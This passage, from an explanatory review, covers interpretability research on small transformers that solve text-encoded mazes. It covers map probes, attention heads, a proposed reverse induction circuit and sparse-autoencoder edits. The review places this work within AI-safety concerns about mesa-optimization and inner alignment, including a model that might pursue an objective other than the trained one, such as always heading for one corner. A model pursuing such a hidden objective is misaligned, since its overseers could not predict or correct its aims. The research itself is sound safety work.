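# Goal and target-position representations in transformers trained to solve mazes

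## Mazes as text, and what would count as a goal representation

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Since 2023, researchers have trained small transformers on mazes written as text. The prompt lists which cells connect and gives a start cell and an end cell, and the network writes out the route between them one cell at a time. The researchers then examine the trained network's internals to find out how it produces the route. This is mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

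A route depends on a map and a target. The map, which much of the literature calls a world model, is an internal representation of which cells connect. The target is the cell that the prompt gives as the end of the path. Information about the target will almost always be present somewhere in the network because the prompt contains it. An internal state counts as a *goal representation* only if it carries the target and changing that state would redirect the path.

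### One maze in 48 tokens

The maze below has nine cells and eight connections. Each cell has a row and a column number. A wall separates any two neighbouring cells that no line joins.

```
(0,0)──(0,1)──(0,2)
         │      │
(1,0)──(1,1)  (1,2)
  │             │
(2,0)──(2,1)  (2,2)
```

Most of the maze studies use a Python library that Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *maze-dataset*, describe in its current form. It turns a maze into four blocks of tokens, always in this order:

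| Block | Tokens | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Connection list | list-start marker, (1,2) ↔ (0,2) ; (0,1) ↔ (1,1) ; (2,0) ↔ (1,0) ; (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ; (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (2,1) ↔ (2,0) ; (0,2) ↔ (0,1) ; (1,0) ↔ (1,1) ; list-end marker | 1–34 |
| Origin | origin-start marker, (0,0), origin-end marker | 35–37 |
| Target | target-start marker, (2,1), target-end marker | 38–40 |
| Path | path-start marker, (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1), path-end marker | 41–48 |

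Each coordinate is a single token, and so is each arrow and each semicolon. The library shuffles the list, so the place of a connection in it reveals nothing about the maze. Walls appear only as missing connections. Nothing in the format marks (0,1) and (0,2) as neighbours on the grid either; to an untrained network they are two arbitrary symbols, and any spatial structure has to come from training. (The library has 19 settings for the text format, which combine into more than 5.8 million variants. Some of what follows depends on the order in the table.)

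*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the library, describes how the program generates paths. It picks two connected cells at random and finds the shortest path between them with A*, a standard search algorithm. Many of the mazes come from randomized depth-first search, which produces mazes without loops, like the one above, so any two cells have exactly one path between them that does not double back.

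The network is trained to predict the next token. At each position t it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t), summed over positions. Tokens within the shuffled list are mostly unpredictable, so some researchers leave the list out of the sum. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) analysed two models, one trained to predict every token and the other only the tokens of the path. At test time the experimenter supplies the prompt up to the path-start marker, appends the network's most probable next token, and repeats until the path-end marker appears. This procedure doesn't enforce the walls, so the network can write a path that goes through one.

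Little of the output requires the target. The first coordinate repeats the origin, and the second is forced because (0,0) has only one neighbour. The route forks at (0,1), where down leads to (2,1) and right leads to (2,2). Choosing between them is the only step that requires both the target and the map. After the fork, every cell has only one way on, so the network only has to stop at the right cell, which it can do without the map by comparing the current cell with the target. A network could therefore score well on individual tokens and respond to the target while using it only to decide when to stop.

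### The parts of a transformer and the tools for opening it

The network has a vector at every token position, called the *residual stream*. This vector starts as a learned embedding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to it. The network predicts token t+1 from the final vector at position t.

*Attention heads* move information between positions. For each position i, a head assigns weights that sum to one across the positions j it can use, and adds the weighted sum of what it reads there to the stream at i. A feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. The *causal mask* restricts a head at position i to positions j ≤ i, meaning position i and those before it. Without the mask, training on next tokens would be pointless, since a head could copy the answer from the next position.

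Researchers use a few tools to read and alter these vectors. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a wall separates two cells. Probing does not change the network.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one from another input. A change in the output shows that the activation has some effect on it. If the output stays the same, either the activation had no effect in that setting or other parts of the network compensated.

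A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that represents an activation using a few features from a large set. It learns these features without labels, so the researcher does not have to guess which properties to look for. But as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out, a feature may not matter for the task even if it is readable and the SAE reconstructs activations well.

### What the causal mask rules out

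Because of the mask, no vector before the target token can depend on the target. Suppose two prompts differ only at position 39, where one has (2,1) and the other (2,2). Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends only on token i and the number i. In each layer, a head at i reads only from positions j ≤ i, and the feed-forward step reads only from i. By induction, the vector at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i in every layer. The two prompts therefore produce identical vectors at positions 1 to 38 and can first differ at position 39, the target token.

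The activations at the list positions therefore do not depend on the target. A probe for the target at those positions can do no better than chance, which is one in nine in this maze if the program draws the endpoints uniformly. Patching the activations at the list positions from one of the two prompts into the other has no effect. Information about the maze itself is also incomplete for most of the list. The cell (0,1) appears in the second, fourth and seventh connections, so no state before position 28 can reflect that it is a fork.

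The network can combine the map and the target only from position 39 onward. This gives it three positions before it writes its first coordinate: the target token, the target-end marker and the path-start marker. It can also keep computing along the path, where every new token brings another pass through the layers. The mask does not determine how much work happens at these late positions. The network might run a whole search there, or it might have worked out earlier, for every pair of cells, which neighbour comes first on the way from one to the other, and then only need the target to select an entry.

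The same restriction has measurable effects in full-sized language models. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 of them on multiple-choice reading questions. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage before the question and options, and 54.5% with the passage last. Encoder models, which have no causal mask, showed practically no gap. The gap arises because the options' vectors are already fixed when the passage arrives, and later tokens can attend to them but cannot update them. With the passage last, repeating the options after it raised accuracy by 8.2 points, and patching in option vectors from the better order raised it by 6.0. The argument above would not apply to a maze format that repeated the connection list after the target or put the target first, so token order matters when comparing studies.

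### Four tests for a goal representation

In this setting, a probe that reads the target from the network with perfect accuracy provides almost no evidence of a goal representation. The token at position 39 *is* the target, and its embedding is one of nine distinct vectors, which a linear classifier can generally separate even in a network with random weights. Reading the target at a later position is slightly stronger evidence, since some attention head must have moved the information there, but it doesn't show that the network uses it.

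A probe on a model's activations should be compared with a probe on the raw input. *Searching for Goals* made this comparison for a transformer agent with about five million parameters that plays the Minecraft-like game Craftax. Probes on the activations predicted the agent's likely goals with high accuracy, but so did probes on the raw input. Using the probes' vectors to push the activations toward another goal did not make the agent pursue it. In a maze whose target is stated in the input, a probe on the raw input can identify the target perfectly, so no probe on the activations can do better.

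More demanding evidence is available. In rising order of strength, a study can show that:

1. a probe decodes the target from some internal state (decoding);
2. a head attends to the target, or to a marker beside it (attention);
3. changing the state that carries the target changes the output (influence);
4. changing it makes the network write a valid path to the new target through the same map (retargeting).

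Only retargeting fully meets the definition of a goal representation. The tests are ordered by the strength of the claim they support, but passing one does not guarantee passing the earlier ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision transformers that count objects, found that probing and patching can each succeed where the other fails. In the final layer, probes could read the count well from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little from them. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different architecture on Sudoku, mazes and abstract puzzles. Many task variables were linearly decodable, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones.

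A head's attention weights show which positions it reads from, but later layers may ignore the information it moves. Low attention to the target doesn't prove that the model ignores the target either, because information can also travel through intermediate tokens. When *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked a model's answer from attending directly to the question, with the question placed last, accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532, partly because intermediate tokens had already picked up the question's content. In the maze format, the target-end and path-start markers are well placed to pass on information about the target in the same way.

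Showing that an internal representation influences the output is weak evidence that it represents the goal, since damaging almost any active part of a network changes its output. Suppose an experimenter changes the internal target from (2,1) to (2,2) without changing the prompt. The network might stop early, write nonsense, or write the old path to (2,1) and then step through the wall to (2,2). The last of these ends at the new target, but none of them counts as retargeting. A retargeted network would write (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2), leaving the old path at the fork.

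The interpretation of a successful intervention depends on where it took place. Patching position 39 before the first layer is the same as editing the prompt, so it shows only that the network responds to its input. A patch in the last layers at the fork may carry over the answer instead of the target, because the state there may already hold the next coordinate. One way to separate the two is to take the patch from a different maze with target (2,2), where the path from (0,1) leads down through (1,1). If the patch carries a target, the network should write (0,2), the correct step in its own maze. If it writes (1,1), the patch has either done nothing or brought along the other maze's answer. The effect of a patch may also last only one step, because the heads can read the old target at position 39 again at every later step.

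### Where the question came from

The interest in finding a goal inside such a small network comes from AI safety. Some researchers worry about *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, possibly a different one from the objective it was trained on. Keeping the two objectives the same is the problem of inner alignment. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a direct solution called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a capable AI has an internal concept of whatever its designers want it to aim at, such as the user's intention, and a general-purpose search process that can work toward any target. The designers would find both and rewire the search process to aim at the concept. Wentworth noted that this leaves open which target to pick, and doubted that the method was robust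 enough to try on a superintelligence.

Most of the criticism in the comments on Wentworth's post was of the search assumption. One commenter thought it probably false for the systems that matter, because search takes a lot of computation and training favours shortcuts. If a system ran something like A*, changing its goal would also mean changing the heuristic that guides its search, since heuristics tend to be specific to a goal. Wentworth replied that in a maze, the straight-line distance between two points, ignoring walls, is a heuristic that works for any start and end. Another commenter pointed to the chess program Stockfish, whose specialised shortcuts for winning would be useless for an aim such as keeping as many pawns as possible.

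Maze transformers are a favourable case for Wentworth here because training gives them a new target with every maze, so a shortcut that works for only one target would fail. This also limits what we can learn from them about systems whose goal comes from training and does not appear in the input.

Michael Ivanitskiy took the idea to AI Safety Camp, a programme of team research projects. The project plan, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, argues that a network which reliably picks the right branch must in some sense have solved the whole maze by the time it produces the first token. That holds when the route forks at the origin, but in the nine-cell maze the network could delay solving the maze until it reaches (0,1).

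In May 2023, before reporting any results, the team set out its hypotheses in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023). One hypothesis is that some layers may represent the target explicitly. The post also offers two accounts of how a path might emerge, and the target plays a quite different role in each.

Under the first account, the network discards dead ends. The idea came from an image-based recurrent network that appeared to solve mazes by repeatedly deleting every cell with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the target. In the example maze, this deletes (2,2), then (1,2), then (0,2), leaving the path to (2,1). The target's only role is to be exempt from deletion. According to the post, the discarding should show up in early layers, but it cannot happen at the list positions because the causal mask prevents them from seeing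 the start and target, which come later.

Under the second account, the network builds several possible paths in parallel, uses the target to select the ones that reach it, and outputs the shortest it finds. A related method, *backward chaining*, starts from the target and steps back toward the current cell: (2,1), (2,0), (1,0), (1,1), (0,1). *Lookahead* is the number of steps a model must search ahead to choose the right next cell, which is four at this fork. Other studies examine *reachability*, whether any path leads from one node to another. Every cell in a connected maze can reach every other, so the more useful question is whether the target lies beyond a particular neighbour. According to the post, a network with fewer layers than the path has steps must handle several steps at once.

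tilmanr and colleagues were not confident that any of this would turn up. They thought it fairly plausible that the models would learn no systematic search at all. Goal retargeting appears in the post as a long-run experiment, an intervention on the model's goal representation "(if it exists)".

That qualification also bears on the main criticism in the comments. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected to a sentence in which a "system" identified alternative objectives that were at least as "rewarding" as the desired one. He asked whether the system was the network or the training process, whether the objectives were internally represented, and who desired the desired one. Can Rager, replying for the team, conceded that the phrasing was unclear. He explained that a transformer may learn something that achieves the same training loss but does not generalise, such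 as going to the top right corner because the target was there during training. Rager's example makes the point testable but leaves open Turner's question about representation. A network that always heads for that corner might hold an internal target or might just have learned to move up and right, and its paths alone would not distinguish the two.

UnSearch's proposal for the 2024 camp, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, set out to study how transformers process internal search and goal representations, and "whether they exist at all". It noted that mazes allow either explicit or implied goals. With an explicit goal, the prompt states the target, as in the table above. Ivanitskiy's earlier plan describes a task with an implied goal. Every node has a numerical label, the training paths all lead to the nearest node whose label is in a secret set, and the prompt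 never mentions the set. Decoding the destination in that task would take more than copying a token from the prompt.

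## The first maze transformers: a decodable map and a head that attends to the target marker

The AI Safety Camp team published its first results in December 2023 in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained many small transformers on the token format shown above and studied two closely, which they named hallway and jirpy. The evidence for a map comes from jirpy, where they could read most of the maze from the vector at a single token, while the evidence about the target comes from hallway, where they found an attention head that attends to the marker just after the target.

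### Two networks

The team trained Hallway only on "forkless" mazes, which are corridors where no cell connects to more than two others. They trained Jirpy on sparsely connected mazes of varying sizes with several forks, and chose it because it performed best among the networks they had trained on complex mazes.

| | hallway | jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1.2 million | about 9.6 million |
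| Layers | 6 | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 16 |
| Width of the residual stream | 128 | 256 |
| Training mazes | 3 million, corridors only | 5 million, varied, with forks |
| Tokens that count in the training loss | all | path only |

The paper's appendix swaps the two parameter counts, which must be a mistake. A standard transformer layer with a residual stream of width d has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in the attention heads and 8d² in the feed-forward step. Hallway's six layers of width 128 therefore have about 1.18 million weights and jirpy's twelve layers of width 256 have about 9.44 million, and the embeddings add a little more. The team's poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues), also gives 1.2 million for hallway and 9.6 million for jirpy.

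In a corridor, the network needs the target only at the origin, to set out in the right direction, and at the end, to stop. In between, it just follows the corridor. Jirpy's mazes can require a choice at any fork, so a network that solves them has to combine the target with the map more often.

### Reaching the target and obeying the walls

The team had both networks generate complete paths, or rollouts, for 256 new mazes of each kind and scored them. A rollout reaches the target if its last coordinate is the target cell. It is valid if it never crosses a wall, even if it doubles back or ends somewhere other than the target. It is exactly correct if it matches the shortest path. The team also checked whether the network's first step away from the origin was correct.

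| Mazes | Network | Reached target | Valid | Exactly correct | First step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 corridors | hallway | 87.1% | 54.3% | 38.3% | 71.5% |
| 6×6 corridors | jirpy | 64.5% | 53.5% | 38.7% | 66.4% |
| 6×6 with forks, no loops | hallway | 94.5% | 37.5% | 24.2% | 67.2% |
| 6×6 with forks, no loops | jirpy | 99.2% | 84.0% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| 7×7 with forks, set A | hallway | 76.6% | 41.4% | 36.7% | 65.6% |
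| 7×7 with forks, set A | jirpy | 98.4% | 29.7% | 29.3% | 60.2% |
| 7×7 with forks, set B | hallway | 28.9% | 74.2% | 17.6% | 66.8% |
| 7×7 with forks, set B | jirpy | 98.4% | 26.6% | 21.1% | 54.3% |

(One of the two 7×7 sets has loops and the other doesn't. The column headings and the caption in the paper disagree about which is which, so they appear here as A and B.)

On the 6×6 forking mazes, the hallway model ended at the target in 94.5% of its rollouts but kept to the open connections in only 37.5%, so at least 57% of its rollouts reached the target with an illegal move. The team describes a typical case as an invalid path, then the goal, then the path-end marker. Some of the paths they drew run into a dead end and then step straight to the target. By the same subtraction, the jirpy model did this much less on 6×6 mazes, in at least 15% of its rollouts, but in at least 69% on 7×7 mazes.

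A network that didn't use the target would rarely end on it, since a 6×6 maze has 35 other cells, so the target clearly affects where these paths end. But the network could reach the target with a very simple mechanism and no map, by outputting plausible cells for a while and then copying the token between the two target markers.

The first step is a more direct measure of route choice, but it needs a baseline, and chance is higher than it looks. In the maze library by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the origin and the target are uniform random draws. Suppose a guesser steps to a random open neighbour. If the origin has k connections and the maze has no loops, exactly one of them leads to the target, so the guess is right with probability 1/k. Averaged over the N cells of such a maze, and leaving out the rare cells with four connections, this comes to

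1/2 + 1/N + n₃/(3N),

where n₃ is the number of cells with three connections. In a 6×6 maze with up to about six such cells, the guesser is right 53% to 58% of the time, unless a filter has removed the short paths. Hallway's 67.2% is better than that.

It is still below what a network could achieve with the map but without the target. For example, a network could follow a rule of always stepping into the branch with the most cells. In the nine-cell maze from the previous section, a path starting at (0,1) has four cells below it, three to the right and one to the left, so the rule goes down, whatever the target is. Over all 72 pairs of origin and target in that maze, the rule gets 59 first steps right, or 82%. In a loop-free maze of 36 cells, its accuracy is lowest, at 75.7%, when a single corridor winds through every cell, and forks only raise it. In corridors of any length, it gets at least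 75% of first steps right. Hallway got 71.5% on corridors, the kind of maze it was trained for, so its first steps don't show that it uses the target to choose a direction.

Whole-path accuracy is better evidence than first-step accuracy that jirpy uses the target. If the largest-branch rule is allowed to stop when it reaches the target, it writes the complete correct path for 49 of the 72 pairs (68%) in the nine-cell maze. It gets the first step right for 82%, but each further fork is another chance for error. Jirpy's accuracy on 6×6 forking mazes falls only from 86.7% for the first step to 82.4% for the whole path. A network that chose branches without using the target would be unlikely to do this, so jirpy very probably does use the target at forks on mazes of the size it was trained on. This behavioural evidence doesn't identify any internal state that carries the target.

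Jirpy had trained on mazes that were dense only within 6×6 subgrids, and its first-step accuracy dropped to 60.2% and 54.3% on 7×7 mazes. With 256 mazes, the standard error is about three points, and picking a random open neighbour would be right 52% to 58% of the time in loop-free mazes of this size. Jirpy chose its first step not much better than chance, yet it still reached the target in 98.4% of rollouts.

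Prompt length is one likely cause. In the token format above, a loop-free 6×6 maze always puts the path-start marker at position 149, and a 7×7 maze puts it at position 201. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report on their poster that later models, which encode relative instead of absolute positions, performed much better on mazes longer and shorter than those in training. If prompt length is the cause, changing it ruined jirpy's route-finding but left its ability to end at the target intact.

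Hallway failed the other way round on set B, where 74.2% of its rollouts obeyed the walls and only 28.9% reached the target. One column of a table with ambiguous labels is not much to build on. Still, together with jirpy's results it suggests that arriving and following the maze are at least partly separate abilities, each of which can fail while the other survives. The open question is how they relate when a network gets everything right. Jirpy might use the target to select a route through its map, with a cruder copying mechanism that takes over when the map fails. Or the two might always run side by side, with the target entering at forks through some shortcut. The percentages fit both accounts. (The first branch causes trouble in other tasks too, most famously on star-shaped graphs, which come up later.)

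### The map at the path-start marker

To find out whether jirpy had an internal map, the team trained linear probes on its residual stream. Each probe covers one side of one cell. It is a vector p_l(x, y, dir), where l is the layer, (x, y) the cell and dir one of the four directions, and it predicts a wall whenever

R_l(t) · p_l(x, y, dir) > 0.5.

Here R_l(t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t. A 6×6 maze needs 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 probes per layer. The team always set t to the path-start marker because it is the last token of the prompt, so it comes after the complete connection list, the origin and the target.

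All 144 probes at a layer read the same vector of 256 numbers. Before the first layer, this vector holds only the embedding of the marker and of its position, which is the same in every loop-free 6×6 maze, so probes applied there could only predict the same walls every time. Of the 144 probes, 24 face the outer wall, which is always present. The other 120 cover the 60 interior edges, each from both sides. A loop-free maze has exactly 35 connections between its 36 cells, so 70 of those 120 probes face an opening and 50 face a wall. A fixed guess of "wall" on the outside and "open" everywhere inside would therefore get 24 + 70 = 94 of 144 right, or 65%.

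Jirpy's probes did far better. They were most accurate at layer 2 of twelve, and accuracy declined towards the output. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report probe accuracies above 90% for the networks that both solved mazes well and had a readable map, with jirpy's the highest. The best layer was also layer 2 in four out of five of these networks, and layer 3 in the rest. A probe can get the outer walls right without any information from the network, so 90% overall means 88% on the interior edges, compared with 58% for the fixed guess. The reconstructed mazes in the paper look largely right, with occasional missing or extra walls.

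If a head only averaged the coordinate tokens in the connection list, the marker would receive the number of connections each cell has, but not which cells they join. The network has to pair the two ends of each connection before collecting the pairs at the marker. tilmanr and colleagues had expected this to take at least two attention layers, which fits the early peak.

The embeddings of the coordinate tokens also contain some spatial information before any attention takes place. The team found that cells close together on the grid had closer embeddings, at least over short distances. This structure is learned in training, but each token's embedding is the same in every maze, so it can reflect the grid but not the walls of a particular maze. A network that relied on it would move to a neighbouring cell through a wall, which is one possible explanation for the illegal moves.

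The map's purpose at this position is less clear. The network uses its final vector at the path-start marker to predict the next token, which is always the origin. It doesn't need a map for that, because it only has to copy a coordinate from five positions back. Either later positions read the map from the marker when the network has to choose a step, or the heads that collect the map work the same way at many positions and the map at the marker is a by-product. The decline in probe accuracy towards the output would fit both explanations, since the vector has to end up in a form that predicts the origin.

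The team also examined the later positions with the Tuned Lens, a learned linear map that translates the vector at a middle layer into the form it would have at the final layer, showing what the network would predict if it stopped there. They applied it to the coordinate tokens of 50 rollouts and compared two groups of cells: all those next to the current cell on the grid, and those joined to it by an open connection. After layer 2, the connected neighbours became relatively more probable, and later layers sharpened the difference. Information about walls therefore starts to appear in the predictions along the path around the depth where the map is easiest to read at the marker.

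None of this involves changing the network, and the team called the case for a causal role "suggestive but incomplete". Barez and colleagues note that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, and by their definition probing alone doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability. How the probes are fitted can also matter. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ordinary least-squares probes with probes penalised for large weights. In a toy transformer, the unpenalised probes decoded the variable, but interventions using their directions failed, even with exhaustive data. Sampling noise gives even an unused direction a small covariance with the variable, which helps explain how such a direction can enter a probe.

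Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that the maze team's earlier work could not isolate causal features with linear probes. They changed the model's paths by editing map features they had found with sparse autoencoders, as the next section describes.

All of the probes were for walls. The team didn't train one for the target.

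### A map that grows with the skill

If jirpy depends on its map to solve mazes, its maze-solving should improve as the map develops. Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested this by training new wall probes on copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The probes improved most during the same periods in which jirpy's maze-solving improved most sharply. They compare this with *grokking*, an abrupt rise in a network's accuracy on examples it has not trained on, which earlier researchers had linked to the formation of structured representations.

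If the map caused the improvement, we would expect the two to appear together, but their timing is weak evidence of causation. Each training step changes the whole network, so anything else jirpy needed to solve mazes, including a way to use the target at forks, would probably have appeared in the same period. Wall probes could not have detected it.

Hallway did not develop a clear linear map at any stage. On their poster, Ivanitskiy and colleagues conclude that a network forms a world model when trained to solve mazes but not when trained to follow paths. This is plausible, because in a corridor a network can look up the current cell in the connection list, find its partner and step there, without ever assembling the whole maze in one place. But jirpy is also eight times as large as hallway, has twice as many layers, was trained on more mazes and received its training signal only from the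 path, and any of these differences might matter. Isolating the effect of forks would require training two otherwise identical networks, one on mazes with forks and one on mazes without.

In the team's wider sweep over many networks, some solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could decode, though the very best had one. The successful networks without a decodable map may have stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot recover, spread it over many positions, or solved the mazes without a map. Width and training time were the only settings that seemed to correlate with performance, and the team considered these correlations too weak to support strong conclusions.

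### How the team found the heads

The evidence about the target comes from hallway, where the team looked for attention heads that contribute to particular predictions. They used *direct logit attribution*. The network scores each possible next token by comparing its final vector with a vector for that token. Because the final vector is a sum of the outputs added along the way, researchers can score each head's part of it separately. For head h in layer l the team computed

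C(l, h) = average over (p, c) of LayerNorm(R_{l,h}(p)) · (E(c) − r(c)),

where p is a prompt, c the correct next token, R_{l,h}(p) the output of the head, E(c) the embedding of the correct token and r(c) the mean embedding of all the other tokens. LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the network itself applies. A large positive value means that the head pushes the final vector towards the right answer and away from the rest. The team did this for several single-token tasks, such as writing the origin, taking the first step, continuing along the path and writing the path-end marker.

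The method measures only a head's direct contribution to the output. It leaves out information that a head passes to later heads, even if the prediction depends on it, so it would miss an early-layer head that fetches the target this way. It also misleads when a later part of the network undoes what an earlier part wrote.

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager (who also worked on the maze study) and colleagues (2023) found that six of the eight heads in one layer of a four-layer language model together removed about 91% of the output of one first-layer head. They then constructed prompts on which that first-layer head appeared to contribute heavily to the right answer. One began "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", and the model predicted "bottom". When they fed the head unrelated text instead, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so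 it could not have come from information in the prompt. They recommend supplementing direct logit attribution with activation patching, which also captures indirect effects.

In the maze study, the team used attribution scores to find heads worth examining and described the analysis as correlational. They left ablations, which remove a component to test its effect on the model, to future work. Their claims about each head's function therefore rest mainly on where it attends.

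### Three heads in hallway

The team numbers layers and heads from zero, so hallway's last layer is layer 5. Head 3 in that layer, which they call an *adjacency head*, attends to cells one step away from the current cell along an open connection. In 200 test cases, nearly all of its attention went to cells at path distance 1, and the rest went to cells at odd distances of 3, 5 or more. These errors are consistent with the head attending to cells that are next to the current cell on the grid but behind a wall. Any path between two neighbouring cells has an odd number of steps, because they would be opposite colours on a chessboard and each step changes colour.

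Before reporting any results, tilmanr and colleagues predicted heads that attend to grid neighbours regardless of walls, and a larger circuit that finds the current cell in the connection list and reads off the cells connected to it. Head 3 behaves like the end of that circuit. Its network, hallway, has no clear linear map, so respecting walls one step at a time evidently doesn't require one. It doesn't require information about the target either, because a cell's neighbours are the same wherever the path is going. Hallway crosses walls in most of its rollouts on forking mazes, so the head can't fully determine the output. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), the workshop version of the study, calls the evidence for adjacency heads "preliminary" and says only that they may play a role in computing valid paths.

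Head 0 in the same layer attends to earlier occurrences of the current cell's token. It does so throughout the sequence, but mainly between the two target markers, where the only token is the target. The target matches the current cell only when the path has reached it, so hallway could use this head to detect when to stop. This would work even after a path full of illegal moves. When the team gave hallway the correct path up to the path-end marker, it did write that marker correctly in every 6×6 forking maze. The head contributes nothing when the network writes the origin. The team attributes this to the same attention pattern, since the current token is then the path-start marker, which is not a cell and has no earlier occurrence.

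The third head, head 2 in layer 1, is the most relevant to a goal representation. In every task the team tried, it attends to the target-end marker, the token immediately after the target. Ivanitskiy and colleagues propose that it belongs to something like an *induction head* running in reverse. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an ordinary induction head predicts B. This takes two steps. First, a head in an early layer records at each position which token came before it. Then a head in a later layer attends to a position whose preceding token was A and copies the token there, B. In the reversed version, the network would first locate the target-end marker, and a later head would attend to the token just before it and retrieve the target. Hallway might then use the target to choose a path at a fork and to recognise the end of the path.

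Hallway's behaviour fits the second half of this guess better than the first. Its paths on 6×6 forking mazes usually end at the target, but its first steps are no better than those of a rule that uses the map but not the target. Even for recognising arrival, the comparison in head 0 might be enough without layer 1.

Simpler explanations also fit the attention pattern. A head in layer 0 may already have copied the target from the preceding position into the vector at the target-end marker. Head 2 would then pick up the target directly, and no later head would be necessary. Alternatively, head 2 may pick up nothing useful. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that has no useful information to retrieve must still attend somewhere, and a marker that occurs exactly once in every prompt is a convenient place. The head attends there in every task, including those that don't depend on the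 target, such as writing the origin, which fits this explanation as well as it fits the others. Of the four tests set out earlier, the head passes the second, which requires attention to the target or to a marker beside it. The study did not apply the third or fourth.

In later work on a related task, *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in small graphs. In the second layer, one kind of head attends to the edges that contain the current node, and another kind attends to the edges that contain the target node. The first kind resembles hallway's adjacency head. The second goes further than head 2 by attending to the target's connections in the edge list, which a network could use to work out a route.

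A patching experiment would settle much of the uncertainty about head 2. One would run hallway on two prompts with the same maze and origin but targets in opposite directions along the corridor, and replace the head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If the model uses the head to choose a direction towards the target, the first step should reverse. If the head is used only to detect arrival, the path should start as before but not stop at the first prompt's target. If the model doesn't use the head's output, the path should not change. On their poster, Ivanitskiy and colleagues list as an open question whether they can "retarget the model to act sensibly with respect to different goals".

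## Editing the map inside a maze transformer

In the group's next study, Spies and colleagues edited the map but not the target. They trained new maze transformers, found internal features that each represent one connection, and switched those features on and off to see whether the network would write a different path. They released the study in December 2024 and presented it at an ICLR 2025 workshop on world models. It is the group's first causal evidence for the map, but it provides only indirect evidence about the target.

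### Stan and Terry

Spies and colleagues trained a large set of networks and kept the most accurate one for each of two ways of encoding token positions.

| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Width of the residual stream | 512 | 512 |
| Parameters | 19,225,660 | 18,963,516 |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |
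| First-layer heads that gather connections | 3 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Features per connection | 2 | 1 |

Stan adds a learned vector for each position in the prompt to the embedding of the token there. Terry instead rotates the queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines a head's attention weights, by an angle that grows with position, so the match depends on how far apart two tokens are. The parameter counts differ by exactly 512 × 512, the size of Stan's table of position vectors.

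Both networks trained only on loop-free mazes. Some were 5×5 with every cell reachable, and others were 6×6 with fewer connections. All sat inside a 7×7 grid, so training covered every coordinate token of a 7×7 maze. Of all the networks in the set, only those with rotary encoding could solve any mazes with more connections than the training mazes; Stan could not, which matters for the edits.

### How a semicolon comes to hold a connection

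Each connection in the prompt takes four tokens, for example (0,1) ↔ (1,1) followed by a semicolon. The second cell is one token before the semicolon, and the first cell is three tokens before it. Spies and colleagues found first-layer heads that attend from each semicolon to one or both of these cells.

Three of Stan's heads, numbered 3, 5 and 7, do this. Head 3 attends more to cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and head 7 attends more to those with an odd sum. Head 5 more often splits its attention between the two cells, and sometimes fills in for head 7. The division works because every connection joins an even cell and an odd one. At the semicolon after (0,1) ↔ (1,1), head 3 fetches (1,1) and head 7 fetches (0,1). Each head would fetch the same cell if the two were listed in the opposite order.

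Together the heads write this vector to the semicolon's residual stream:

Σ over heads h and cells c of a(h, c) · W_OV(h) · t(c).

Here t(c) is the embedding of cell c, a(h, c) is the attention from head h to that cell, and W_OV(h) is the matrix that maps the head's input to its output. The sum runs over the two cells of the connection, so the result identifies the pair.

Beyond position 100 or so, Stan's three heads instead attend five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the previous connection. A 5×5 maze without loops has 24 connections, and its last semicolon is at position 96 in the paper's numbering, so the change begins at about the point that only the larger training mazes reach. Semicolons past that point would then hold the previous connection instead of their own. A later head that searches the whole list for a connection could still find it.

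In jirpy, linear probes had recovered almost the whole maze from a single token. The map in Stan and Terry's first layer is more like a table that later layers can read, with one connection per semicolon.

### One feature or two

Spies and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders because linear probes had not given them a way to change a network's path. They trained one autoencoder for each network on the residual stream after the first layer, each with four times as many features as the stream has dimensions. On average, about 21 features were active at once for Terry and 28 for Stan.

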